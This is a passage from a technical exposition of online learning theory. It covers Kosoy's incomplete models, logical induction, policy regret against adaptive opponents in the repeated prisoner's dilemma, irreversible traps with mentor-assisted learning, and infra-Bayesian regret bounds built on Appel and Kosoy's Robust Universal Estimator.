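The even-bits rule is much easier to learn if the models in the pool don't have to predict the odd bits. Bauwens and Kuznetsov describe a way to do this for classification. Suppose a learner receives video files one at a time and has to say whether each film is in color. A fairly simple program may be able to tell, but any realistic model of which films will arrive would be extremely complex. If the models in a Solomonoff-style mixture take the films as given and predict only the labels, the total error on the labels is at most k ln 2 plus a constant for a k-bit classifier, however complex the films are. But the designer has to decide in advance which parts of the sequence the models don't have to predict.

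Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, lets each hypothesis decide this for itself. An *incomplete model* is a set of probability distributions over infinite sequences. The even-bits model, for example, contains every distribution in which the even bits are certain to be 1, whatever it assigns to the odd bits. The model is true if the real distribution is anywhere in the set. Several incomplete models can be true at once, and an adversary may choose the real distribution from the set, even in response to the learner's forecasts. (Kosoy later used similar sets in a theory of how agents should choose actions.)

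Besides predicting some observations and skipping others, an incomplete model can restrict an observation's probabilities without fixing them exactly. If each observation is 0, 1, 2 or 3, a model can require the next one to be odd without preferring 1 or 3. With three possible observations, a model can require each to have a probability of at least 0.1, which would suit a sensor that reports a uniformly random value 30% of the time.

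An incomplete model can't take part in a Bayesian mixture directly, because it may not assign a definite probability to what happened. Kosoy therefore represents the models by gamblers, which are rules for betting against the forecaster. The forecaster's probabilities serve as prices. If the forecaster gives the next bit a 70% chance of being a 1, a share that pays $1 if the bit is a 1 costs 70 cents. The even-bits gambler buys such shares whenever the price for an even bit is too low, and doesn't bet on odd bits.

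### The price that stops the gamblers from profiting

The forecaster sets its prices so that the gamblers as a group can't win. Suppose one gambler is sure that the next bit is a 1 and, at price p, buys 0.2 × (1 − p) shares. Another thinks the chance of a 1 is 50% and buys 0.8 × (0.5 − p), where a negative number means selling. At 60 cents, the first buys 0.08 shares and the second sells 0.08. Their trades cancel, so they can't profit as a group whether the bit is a 0 or a 1.

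In this simple case the price is the weighted average of the gamblers' beliefs, as in a Bayesian mixture. If the bit is a 1, about 3 cents passes from the second gambler to the first. If this keeps happening, the second gambler runs out of money and has to bet less, so the price rises toward $1.

Kosoy's gamblers can bet on whole infinite sequences, and the size of a bet can depend on the forecast in complicated ways. If the bets change continuously with the forecast, a fixed-point theorem guarantees a forecast at which the combined bet can't make money, whatever happens. Without continuity, there may be no such forecast. For example, a gambler that buys one share at any price below 50 cents and sells one at any price from 50 cents up has a chance to win at every price.

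To handle an infinite list of gamblers, Kosoy limits how much each one can lose, gives smaller weights to those further down the list, and chooses the forecast so that the weighted sum of their bets never makes a profit. Because the other gamblers' losses are limited, this prevents any individual gambler from winning an unlimited amount.

The convergence theorem follows from choosing suitable gamblers for each model. The sets are convex, meaning they contain every average of their members. If a forecast lies outside a closed convex set, some bet against it has a positive expected profit under every distribution in the set. If an incomplete model were true and the forecasts kept contradicting it by some fixed margin, its gamblers' winnings would grow without limit, which the prices prevent. Kosoy proves that for any countable list of incomplete models that meets some technical conditions,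 a single forecaster's forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every true model on the list.

The theorem also covers long-range forecasts. If each even bit repeats the odd bit before it, the forecaster learns to assign high probability to the same repetition a hundred pairs later, even if it cannot predict either bit in that pair.

### Logical induction

Kosoy adapted this method from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which used it for uncertainty about mathematics. A reasoner that knows how to compute the 87,653rd digit of π but hasn't done so still needs a probability that the digit is a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help here, because it requires the reasoner to be certain of everything that follows from what it already knows.

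Each day, their reasoner assigns a price to every mathematical statement, while a slow process of deduction publishes theorems. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true. *Traders* are programs that buy and sell shares, and the time each has to compute its strategy grows only polynomially with the number of days. A trader can be extremely narrow. For example, one might only compare the price of a statement with the price of its double negation, then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one.

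A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could exploit the market by buying one share every day. It would risk a finite amount before the proof appeared and gain 50 cents a day afterward. A *logical inductor* is a set of daily prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

Garrabrant and colleagues construct one in three steps:

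1. They list all efficient traders and limit the losses of each one. A separate copy of every trader runs with each possible budget of b dollars.
2. They combine the copies into one large trader, in which trader number k with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b).
3. On day n, they search for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true.

The combined trader's total gain is then less than $1. The other copies lose a total of at most $2 after weighting, so trader k with budget b can gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. The system is a weighted mixture of narrow programs, but its guarantee limits their winnings from bets rather than regret.

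Among other things, this condition implies that the price of every statement converges, because otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high, and that the limiting prices are logically consistent. The reasoner also learns to anticipate proofs. Suppose an efficient program writes down one theorem a day, and the proofs take 1 day, 10 days, 100 days and so on. As n grows, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, long before its proof appears.

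### Convergence without a timetable

Users can't determine from these betting theorems when to start trusting the forecasts. Kosoy proves that a suitable forecaster exists and shows what happens in the limit, but gives no convergence rate and ignores computing time. In logical induction, the proven cap on a trader's winnings is finite but can be enormous. For trader number 20 with a budget of $10, the cap is $3.2 billion.

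No program can compute, for every provable statement and every margin, a day after which a logical inductor's price for that statement must stay within that margin of $1. If one could, we could test whether any statement is provable by searching for a proof while watching its price. If the statement is provable, the search eventually finds a proof. If it isn't, its price stays some distance below $1 in the long run, so for a small enough margin the price will be too low after the computed day. The test would always end with the right answer, which is impossible because no program can decide provability in general. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

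The original even-bits problem can be solved without the betting method. Kosoy points out that if only the next bit matters, a rule that covers just the even bits is a case of sleeping experts, and the specialists algorithm gives a finite bound with very little computation. Betting is needed for hypotheses that constrain an observation without assigning it definite probabilities, or that concern the distant future. Kusum obtains explicit bounds for some of these hypotheses, including those that give just a range for the probability of the next bit, but the bounds apply only to a predictor with access to a reflective oracle.

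## The repeated prisoner's dilemma: when following one expert changes what happens next

Most of the learners so far only made predictions. A forecast doesn't change the weather, so we can ask what another forecaster would have lost on the same days. But actions often change what happens next, in which case a different policy might have led to different situations.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. Suppose a learner plays 100 rounds against an opponent using *tit-for-tat*, a strategy that cooperates in round 1 and then copies the learner's previous move.

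### The same game scored two ways

Suppose the learner runs Hedge with two experts, "always cooperate" and "always defect". After each round, Hedge calculates what each expert would have earned against the move the opponent actually made. Defecting would have earned 2 points more if the opponent cooperated (5 against 3) and 1 point more if the opponent defected (1 against 0), so weight moves toward defection in every round. If we rescale the payoffs to losses between 0 and 1 and tune the learning rate for 100 rounds, the odds in favor of defection are at least 10 to 1 after 50 rounds and at least 111 to 1 after 100.

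With rewards instead of losses, regret is the best expert's total minus the learner's. A learner who always defects gets this record:

| Round | Opponent's move | Defecting earned | Cooperating would have earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperate | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | defect | 1 | 0 |
| 3 to 100 | defect | 98 | 0 |
| Total | | 104 | 3 |

Constant defection earns 104 points and has no regret. Constant cooperation earns 300 points but has a regret of 200, because the opponent then cooperates 100 times, and defecting against those same moves would have earned 500.

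Nobody could have earned the 500 points, because the opponent would have stopped cooperating after the first defection. Better tuning won't help, because every round of cooperation adds at least one point of ordinary regret. Any learner with low ordinary regret must therefore defect nearly all the time.

### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, fix the definition. They write the loss in round t as a function fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) of all the learner's moves up to then. Ordinary regret compares the learner's total loss with the smallest value, over fixed actions y, of

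sum over t of fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y).

This is the loss of a learner who secretly plays y while the opponent reacts to the original moves. *Policy regret* replaces it with

**sum over t of fₜ(y, …, y),**

the loss of a learner who really had played y throughout. In the example, constant defection has a policy regret of 300 − 104 = 196 points and constant cooperation has none. If the losses don't depend on earlier moves, as in weather forecasting, the two measures are the same.

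Arora and his coauthors point out that a learner can have low ordinary regret even when it performs badly. Suppose one action makes the opponent impose the maximum loss on every action in the next round. A learner that keeps choosing it suffers the maximum loss in every round after the first, but its regret stays low because every other action has the same loss in those rounds.

Low policy regret is impossible against opponents with unlimited memory. Suppose there are two actions, and call the learner's more likely first action y. The opponent assigns no loss in round 1. In each later round, it assigns a loss of 1 to both actions if the learner started with y, and 0 otherwise. The learner starts with y with probability at least one half, so its expected loss over 10,000 rounds is about 5,000 or more. Always playing the other action would have led to no loss. The learner's ordinary regret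 is zero, because both actions have the same loss in every round.

### Seeing only the chosen action's result

Hedge needs the loss of every expert in every round. A player who knows the payoff table can calculate what the other move would have earned against the opponent's last move, but must try a different course of play to learn how the opponent would react to it.

Theorists study this kind of feedback as the *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler chooses among K slot machines and sees only the payout of the chosen one. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, adapted Hedge to it. Their algorithm, *Exp3*, works as follows for rewards between 0 and 1:

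1. With a small probability γ, choose an action uniformly at random. Otherwise choose one with probability proportional to its weight.
2. Divide the reward by the total probability of having chosen that action. Credit the result to the action, and credit 0 to all the others.
3. Multiply each action's weight by e^(γ × credit / K).

The division makes up for the missing observations. An action chosen 10% of the time that earns 0.5 receives a credit of 5 when chosen and 0 otherwise, so its average credit matches the 0.5 it earns. But the credits vary widely, so the learner needs more rounds to average them out. With γ tuned for T rounds, expected regret is at most 2.63√(TK ln K). This bound contains K itself, while Hedge's contains only the logarithm of the number of experts. Auer and colleagues proved that regret of order √(KT) is unavoidable.

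Often there are many experts but few actions. *Exp4*, from the same paper, gives each expert a weight and averages their recommendations. After acting, it credits every expert in proportion to the probability that the expert gave to the chosen action, so one observation informs the learner about many experts at once. If the pool includes an expert that recommends all actions equally, the bound is 2.63√(TK ln N) for N experts. Over 10,000 rounds, the bounds compare as follows:

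| Pool | All results seen (Hedge) | Only the chosen result seen |
|---|---|---|
| 2 actions | 59 | 310 (Exp3) |
| 1,000 actions | 186 | 21,900 (Exp3) |
| 1,000 experts, 2 actions | 186 | 978 (Exp4) |
| 1,000,000 experts, 2 actions | 263 | 1,380 (Exp4) |

The bound of 21,900 is useless, since nobody can lose more than 10,000 units in 10,000 rounds. *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025) lowers the constant from 2.63 to 2, even if the learner doesn't know T, but the bound is still about 16,600.

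When there are few actions, Exp4 can use a huge pool of narrow policies with little increase in its regret bound. But these bounds apply only to ordinary regret, and both algorithms end up defecting against tit-for-tat.

### Following one expert for longer

Arora and colleagues fix Exp3 with *mini-batching*. The learner divides the game into blocks, keeps the same action for a whole block, and passes the block's average loss to Exp3 as the loss for a single round. If the opponent reacts only to the learner's last m moves, then after the first m rounds of a block it behaves exactly as if the learner had always played that action.

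Tit-for-tat has m = 1. In a block of ten rounds, cooperating throughout earns 30 points if the learner cooperated in the round before the block and 27 if it defected. Defecting throughout earns 14 or 10 points, respectively. Cooperation earns more in both cases, so Exp3's updates now favor it.

If Exp3's regret over J rounds is at most R(J), policy regret with blocks of τ rounds is at most

**τ × R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.**

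The first term is Exp3's regret multiplied by the block length. The second covers the rounds when the opponent is still reacting to the previous block, and the third covers an unfinished block at the end. For two actions, 10,000 rounds and blocks of ten, the total is about 985 + 1,000 + 10 = 1,995 units. A unit is 5 points, so the bound guarantees the learner an average of at least about 2 points per round, compared with 3 for constant cooperation and 1 for constant defection. In a 100-round game, the bound exceeds 90 units, which is too loose to be useful because even constant defection has a policy regret of only 39 units.

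With the best block length, policy regret grows like T^(2/3) instead of √T. Dekel, Ding and colleagues proved in *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) that this rate is the best possible when the learner sees only the loss of the action it chose. Seeing the losses of all actions may not help. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) constructs an opponent that remembers two moves and always assigns the same loss to both available actions, so seeing both losses gives the learner no extra information, and regret is again of order T^(2/3).

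Arora and colleagues compare the learner with fixed actions. De Farias and Megiddo, in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, had earlier allowed experts that are themselves strategies and may react to the opponent. Their *Strategic Experts Algorithm* proceeds in phases:

1. In phase i, with probability 1/i, pick an expert at random. Otherwise pick the one with the best average so far.
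2. Follow it for one round the first time it is picked, two rounds the second time, three the third, and so on.
3. Update its average using only the rewards it actually earned while in charge.

With probability 1, the algorithm's long-run average reward is at least as high as the average each expert earned during the phases when the algorithm followed it. This holds against any opponent, but an expert may have earned little because earlier experts had antagonized the opponent. De Farias and Megiddo assume a forgiving opponent, which they call *flexible*, so that the algorithm can compete with what the best expert would have earned if followed from the beginning. Against such an opponent, each expert's average reward must approach a fixed value from any history, at a minimum speed, as the algorithm keeps following that expert.

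Tit-for-tat is flexible toward the two constant experts, because the past affects only the first round of a phase. It is not flexible toward an expert that also plays tit-for-tat, because the moves just before that expert takes over affect every later round, even though each player responds only to the other's last move. Starting from mutual cooperation, the expert earns 3 points per round. If it takes over just after the learner's first defection, the two players take turns defecting forever and it averages 2.5. After mutual defection, it earns 1.

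In *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*, de Farias and Megiddo found that the original schedule includes too little exploration. It picks a random expert in phase i with probability 1/i, which gives about 14 random picks in the first million phases, and the number of phases required for their bound grows exponentially with the number of experts. Raising the probability to 1/√i gives about 2,000 random picks and makes that growth polynomial.

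### Which opponents a learner can handle

An opponent that looks back only one round can still punish a single defection forever. Suppose it cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round. If the learner defects once, the opponent defects in the next round. Its own defection then causes it to defect again in the round after that, and so on in every later round.

Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) show in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that this is a general problem. They define a version of policy regret in which the comparison strategy can react to the opponent and change over time. Players who look back only one round can still carry information forward through their own moves, which can make low regret impossible. Liu and colleagues therefore require the influence of earlier rounds on both the opponents and the comparison strategy to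 fade exponentially. They also require the comparison strategy to change slowly. Tit-for-tat with occasional random mistakes qualifies, but exact tit-for-tat doesn't.

Under these conditions low regret is possible, but the general method relies on a subroutine that solves hard optimization problems. The efficient algorithms need further assumptions. One controls a weaker measure of regret that considers deviations in a single round at a time. In a two-player game, its theorem covers only opponents whose chance of cooperating varies by at most about 7 percentage points between any two histories, which excludes strategies like tit-for-tat. Another algorithm handles stronger reactions if the opponents change their strategies slowly and never rule out any action, but halving its average regret takes about 16 times as many rounds.

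Another approach limits how strongly the opponent reacts, however long it remembers. In *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) assume that the effects of past play on expected losses add up to at most order √T over T rounds. Ordinary and policy regret then differ by at most that order. Their algorithm also has regret of only about log² T against one trusted baseline policy. But the assumption fails for tit-for-tat, which reacts at full strength in every round. Choosing "always cooperate" as the baseline wouldn't protect the learner either, because defection beats cooperation against any fixed sequence of moves.

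The largest improvement comes from assuming that the opponent's way of reacting can be learned. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) achieves policy regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, and proves a matching lower bound. Its games are much more complex than the prisoner's dilemma, with hidden states and policies that depend on the history. The opponent must respond to the learner's last m policies by a fixed rule, and the response must change smoothly as those policies change. The T^(2/3) lower bound applies instead to opponents that can vary the losses arbitrarily over time.

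Arora's algorithm keeps every model of the world and the opponent that fits the data. It follows the policy that looks best under the most favorable of these models, and chooses again when the data contradict that model or a time limit expires. The time limits double, so the learner rarely switches policies if its model continues to fit the data.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

All these methods learn by trying actions, which assumes that the learner can recover from a bad one. This assumption fails in Kosoy's pair of environments with opposite traps, and *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) quantifies the loss. Suppose the good state gives a reward of 1 per round and the bad state gives 0. If an agent takes action A first with probability q, its expected regret over T rounds is (1 − q)T in one environment and qT in the other, so it is at least T/2 in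 one of them.

The prisoner's dilemma can contain such a trap too. Suppose the opponent is either the grudge-holder or someone who always cooperates. The two behave identically until the learner defects. A learner that never defects gives up 2 points per round if the opponent always cooperates, but a single defection against the grudge-holder ends cooperation for good. Over 100 rounds, every learner has an expected policy regret of at least 98 points against one of the two.

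Exploring algorithms make this worse. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, Exp3 gives each action a probability of at least 0.0045 in every round, so on average it takes each one at least 45 times, even if one causes permanent damage. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that algorithms with low regret on broad enough classes typically end up in every trap they encounter.

Kosoy's remedy is an advisor who can act in the agent's place. An agent with finitely many hypotheses can still approach the best possible reward if the advisor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the idea to infinitely many states. Its agent asks a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar ones. The agent's regret relative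 to the mentor and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than T.

The guarantee is weak when situations differ in many ways. If n numbers describe a state, the regret bound over T rounds grows like T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). For n = 10, halving the bound on average regret takes about four million times as many rounds. Without a mentor, an agent can sometimes protect itself by abstaining. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) proves low regret for a cautious algorithm that abstains, when situations come from a fixed distribution.

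### Conditions for choosing among narrow policies

Before selection by past performance has a guarantee in a reactive environment, a collection of narrow policies needs several things that a collection of predictors doesn't:

- The learner must judge each policy by stretches in which it actually followed that policy.
- The effects of earlier policies must fade during those stretches.
- Trying a policy must not cause permanent damage, unless an advisor can prevent it.
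- The pool must be small enough for the learner to try every policy in it.

The limit on pool size is especially restrictive for narrow rules. Suppose there are ten kinds of situation and two possible actions in each. Twenty rules, one for each pair of a situation and an action, combine into 1,024 complete policies. If the environment doesn't react, Exp4 can treat each complete policy as an expert, and its regret bound falls below 0.1 units per round after about 9,600 rounds. In a reactive environment, the reward after one rule's action may depend on which rules acted earlier, so the learner can't score the rules separately and has to try whole policies. Mini-batched Exp3 with m = 1 then needs about 400 million rounds for the main term of its bound to fall that low.

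Arora's 2026 algorithm avoids trying every policy, because data gathered under one policy can rule out models that made another look attractive. Its regret bound depends on how hard the models are to tell apart, not directly on the number of policies. But the learner now selects policies by predicting how the opponent would react to them, even if it has never tried them, rather than by their past performance. The guarantee therefore requires the true reaction rule to be among its models.

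## Infra-Bayesian regret bounds from weighted partial hypotheses

The algorithm from Arora's *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) has a guarantee only if the opponent's true reaction rule is among its models. *Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, requires a weaker assumption. Its hypotheses are incomplete models like those in Kosoy's work on forecasting, but the agent also uses them to choose actions. For example, an agent could know that its opponent never defects twice in a row and have no view about anything else the opponent does.

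### Laws and the adversary who obeys them

Infra-Bayesians call such a hypothesis a *law*. A law is a set of allowed probability distributions. An imaginary adversary named Murphy, who knows the agent's policy, picks the distribution from this set that gives the policy the lowest expected reward. That expected reward is the policy's value under the law.

The worst case is a sensible standard when someone else controls what the hypothesis leaves open. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives an example with two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. Omega, who can predict both the answers and the agent's guesses, chooses which question to ask. A right guess wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. A Bayesian who thinks Omega's choice is independent of the answers expects to gain 5 cents per bet. But both guesses are right only a quarter of the time.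 Otherwise, Omega can ask a question the Bayesian gets wrong, so the true average is a loss of 47.5 cents. An infra-Bayesian can use a law that fixes the probabilities of the answers and leaves Omega's choice open. Betting loses money under the worst distribution the law allows, so this agent declines.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee et al., 2026) uses a bandit with two arms, each giving a reward of 1 or 0. The law allows any reward probability from 0.3 to 0.7 on arm 1 and from 0.4 to 0.8 on arm 2, and Murphy may choose new probabilities every round. The agent should pull arm 2 because it guarantees an average reward of 0.4, compared with 0.3 for arm 1.

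Let V(M) be the highest average reward per round that the agent can guarantee under law M. *Infra-Bayesian regret* against M over T rounds is

**the largest value of [T × V(M) − the agent's expected total reward] in any environment that obeys M.**

In the example, the law guarantees 400 units over 1,000 rounds. Always pulling arm 1 might earn only 300, so its regret is 100. Always pulling arm 2 has no regret, even if arm 1 happens to yield 0.7 every round and arm 2 only 0.4. Its ordinary regret would then be 300.

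This is a weaker standard than the best action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy (2025) adopt it in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* because, in some problems with many steps per episode, regret against the best policy in hindsight has a lower bound that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

The standard is higher when more specific laws are also true. Suppose a second law guarantees that arm 1 pays at least 0.5 on average and does not constrain arm 2. If both laws hold, an agent with low regret against both must earn nearly 0.5 per round. In general, an agent with low regret against every law in its class does about as well as the most favorable true law guarantees, so it can take advantage of a favorable environment if its class includes a law that describes what makes the environment favorable.

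### Laws as the arms of a bandit

Kosoy has pointed out that known algorithms can already learn a finite set of laws, provided that the agent's life consists of separate episodes and no state carries over between them. The method has three steps:

1. For each law, find the policy with the best guaranteed reward in one episode.
2. Treat these N policies as the arms of Exp3.
3. In each episode, follow the policy that Exp3 draws, then give Exp3 the episode's total reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

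If law k is true, its policy would earn at least V(k) on average in any episode, because Murphy must obey the law every time. Over T episodes, the policy's expected total is therefore at least T × V(k). Exp3 falls short of the policy's total by at most 2.63√(TN ln N), so its infra-Bayesian regret against every true law has the same bound. With 10 laws and 10,000 episodes, the bound is about 1,260 units, or 0.13 per episode.

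Exp3 bounds ordinary regret, which was misleading against tit-for-tat. Ordinary regret isn't a problem here because V(k) is a lower bound that holds after any history. For instance, every episode could be a 100-round prisoner's dilemma against a new opponent, and one law could be that the opponent plays tit-for-tat. The policy for that law cooperates for 99 rounds and defects in the last, which earns 302 points.

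In the simplest infra-Bayesian version of the compatibility argument, each policy in the pool relies on a partial description of the world, and an ordinary weighting algorithm gives the whole pool a regret bound.

But the bound is useful only for small pools. With 1,000 laws and 10,000 episodes, it is as useless as it was for 1,000 actions. Exp3 learns about a law only by following that law's policy, so it wastes the evidence that an episode often contains about many other laws.

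### The Robust Universal Estimator

Appel and Kosoy use that evidence in a setting where, each round, the agent chooses an action, sees an observation, and calculates a reward between 0 and 1 from the two. A law gives each action a convex set of allowed distributions over observations. An action can be a policy for an entire episode, in which case the observation is the full record of that episode.

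Their method first estimates what each action would lead to and then decides what to do. The estimates come from the *Robust Universal Estimator*, or RUE, which works like a small prediction market, as logical induction does. With N laws, the bettors are:

- one bettor for each law, with starting wealth 1/(2N);
- a pessimistic bettor with almost half the total wealth, who bets that rewards will be lower than the market's estimate;
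- a bettor with a tiny amount of wealth who considers all observations equally likely, and whose only purpose is to prevent division by zero.

RUE measures disagreement by squared *Hellinger distance*. For distributions q and m, this is

H²(q, m) = 1 − sum over observations o of √(q(o) × m(o)).

The distance between two distributions is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they have no possible observation in common. The distance from an estimate to a law is the distance to the closest distribution that the law allows, so an estimate that the law allows has distance 0.

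Each round then goes as follows:

1. For every action, RUE finds the estimate q that minimizes a wealth-weighted sum. Each law's bettor contributes 2 × H² from q to its law, and the pessimist contributes ε times the expected reward under q, where ε is about √(ln 2 / T).
2. The agent acts and sees an observation o.
3. RUE multiplies the wealth of each law's bettor by √(m(o)/q(o)) + H²(q, m), where m is the allowed distribution closest to q.
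4. It multiplies the pessimist's wealth by 1 + ε × (expected reward − actual reward).

Suppose an action can only succeed or fail, and the bettors for two laws have equal wealth. The first law requires a success rate of at least 0.8 and the second a rate of at most 0.4. Leaving the pessimist aside, the estimate that balances them is 0.61. After a success, the first bettor's wealth is multiplied by 1.168 and the second's by 0.832. After a failure, the factors are 0.738 and 1.262. Both pairs average 1, so total wealth stays the same in either case.

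Appel and Kosoy designed the bets to keep total wealth at 1. At the minimum of the weighted sum, a small change to q in any direction leaves the sum unchanged to first order. When we write this condition out for each observation, we get constant total wealth.

### Why a true law's bettor cannot keep winning

No bettor can have more than the total wealth of 1. A law's bettor starts with 1/(2N), so the logarithm of its wealth can rise by at most ln(2N).

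Suppose the bettor's law is true and Murphy picks the distribution θ from the law's set. Since m is the closest distribution to q in that set, moving from m toward θ can't reduce the distance to q. The average of √(q(o)/m(o)) under θ is therefore at most its average under m, which is 1 − H²(q, m). The bettor's multiplier is at least √(m(o)/q(o)), so its inverse averages at most 1 − H²(q, m) under θ. The multiplier's logarithm then averages at least H²(q, m).

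So the bettor profits whenever the estimate contradicts its law, whatever Murphy does within the law. Because these profits are limited, so is the contradiction. With probability at least 1 − δ,

**sum over rounds of the expected H² from the estimate to the true law ≤ ln(2N/δ).**

Apart from δ, this bound is the Bayesian mixture's penalty of ln(1/w) for a prior weight of w = 1/(2N). With 1,000 laws and δ = 0.001, the sum is at most 14.5, however many rounds the agent plays. The result holds for hypotheses that assign no definite probabilities.

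The estimate can satisfy every true law and still be too hopeful, which is why RUE needs the pessimist. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a law on which some arm pays at least 0.7. If the arm really pays 0.8 and the estimate is 0.9, the law's bettor has no reason to object. But the pessimist profits from the excess of 0.1. Over 10,000 rounds its wealth would grow several thousandfold, and it can only double, so the estimate must come down. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total overestimate of rewards is at most

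√T × (2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ))).

For 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.001, that is 538 units. The pessimist changes any single estimate only slightly. In the example with two laws, giving it half the wealth lowers the estimate from 61.0% to 60.6%.

RUE needs a finite list of laws, but Appel and Kosoy extend it to many infinite classes by choosing finitely many laws so that every law in the class is close to at least one of them. They then enlarge each chosen law to include all distributions within a small distance of it. If some law in the class is true, the enlarged version of a nearby chosen law is also true. This doesn't work with complete models, because a complete model that is slightly wrong is false.

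### From estimates to actions

RUE's accuracy bound covers only the actions the agent takes. An agent that never pulls arm 2 can be wrong about it forever, so it has to weigh the reward it might lose by exploring against what it might learn.

Appel and Kosoy measure this trade-off with a *decision-estimation coefficient*, which they adapt from work on complete models. The agent picks a probability distribution p over actions. An imaginary opponent then gives each law M a weight μ(M), with the weights summing to at most 1, in order to maximize

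sum over M of μ(M) × [V(M) − estimated reward of p].

The opponent has to keep the sum of μ(M) × (expected H² from the estimate to M under p) at or below ε². (This ε is separate from the pessimist's.) The coefficient is the smallest maximum that the agent can achieve by its choice of p. The opponent can give full weight to a law that p can't distinguish from the estimate, so the agent should choose a p that achieves what that law guarantees. If a law's expected H² from the estimate is 2ε², the opponent can give it a weight of at most one half, because the agent will soon find out whether it is true.

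For example, suppose the estimated success rates are 0.5 for arm 1 and 0.3 for arm 2. Law A guarantees a success rate of at least 0.5 on arm 1 and does not constrain arm 2. Law B guarantees at least 0.9 on arm 2 and does not constrain arm 1. With 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, the limit ε² is about 0.0006.

| Share of pulls on arm 2 | Opponent's maximum |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 |
| 7.5% | 0.03 |
| 100% | 0.20 |

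If the agent never pulls arm 2, it can't test law B and may be missing 0.4 per round. If it always pulls arm 2, it gives up 0.2 compared with what law A guarantees. Pulling arm 2 about 7.5% of the time is best.

The full algorithm, *Estimations to Decisions*, solves this problem anew every round with RUE's latest estimates. It also discards a law once the accumulated distance between the estimates and that law exceeds ln(2N/δ). Let D(ε) be the coefficient for the worst possible estimate. Against every true law in the class,

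**regret ≤ 2T × D(ε) + the bound on total overestimate + 2Tδ, with ε = √(ln(2N/δ)/T).**

With 1,000 laws, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.001, the last two terms total 558 units. If D(ε) equaled ε, the first term would be 762 and the whole bound 1,320, or 0.13 per round. Regret would then grow like √T, apart from logarithmic factors.

The theorem requires that at least one law in the class be true and that its guarantees be the same in every round. Murphy may remember the past, but the agent's actions cannot worsen the law's guarantees in later rounds, so the theorem does not cover traps that outlast an episode. The agent must also know the horizon T, although restarting with a longer horizon each time removes this requirement.

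Finally, D(ε) has to shrink quickly as ε shrinks. If it shrinks like some power of ε, regret grows more slowly than T. Appel and Kosoy also prove that if D(ε) shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below a constant times T^q for any q less than 1. Their upper and lower bounds don't always match. When D(ε) shrinks like √ε, for instance, the upper bound grows like T^(3/4) and the lower bound like √T.

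### Narrow laws in problems with many steps

Appel and Kosoy apply the method to episodes in which an agent moves among S states for H steps, with A actions available and Murphy influencing each transition. They prove a regret bound of order H√(S³AT) over T episodes, up to logarithmic factors. The previous bound grew as T^(2/3). If we adjust for the two results' different reward scales and ignore constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller once T exceeds S⁷A, which is 20 million episodes for ten states and two actions.

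The proof uses narrow hypotheses, called laws here. For each state and step, a narrow law specifies one recommended action and sets a single lower limit on a combination of that action's reward and the next state. It doesn't constrain any other action. Appel and Kosoy show that every complete description of Murphy's options has a corresponding narrow law that is true whenever the description is. Low regret against the narrow law implies low regret against the full description, so to achieve low regret, a learner needs to know only what one good policy can rely on.

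RUE requires a lot of computation because it has to balance its bettors for every action, and each action here is a policy for a whole episode. With ten states, ten steps and two actions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies. Appel and Kosoy state that their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm achieves regret of order √T in this problem. An existing efficient algorithm achieves this regret only if the agent can see the opponent's actions, which rarely makes sense when the "opponent" is the unexplained part of the world. So the theorem shows that weighted partial hypotheses can guide an agent with low regret, but not that a computationally feasible agent could work this way in a rich environment.

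### Testing the guarantee on square-free positions

Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, asks what such a bound guarantees when no hypothesis describes the whole environment. His test case is the earlier sequence with 1s at the square-free positions. Every fourth bit is 0, and a very simple law describes this pattern.

Suppose the agent forecasts each bit as in the rain game, with a score of 1 minus the loss. The law fixes every fourth bit at 0 and lets Murphy choose the others. The agent can score 1 on each fourth bit. On the others, a forecast of 0.5 scores ½ whatever Murphy does, and nothing guarantees more. The value of the law is therefore

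**¼ × 1 + ¾ × ½ = 5/8.**

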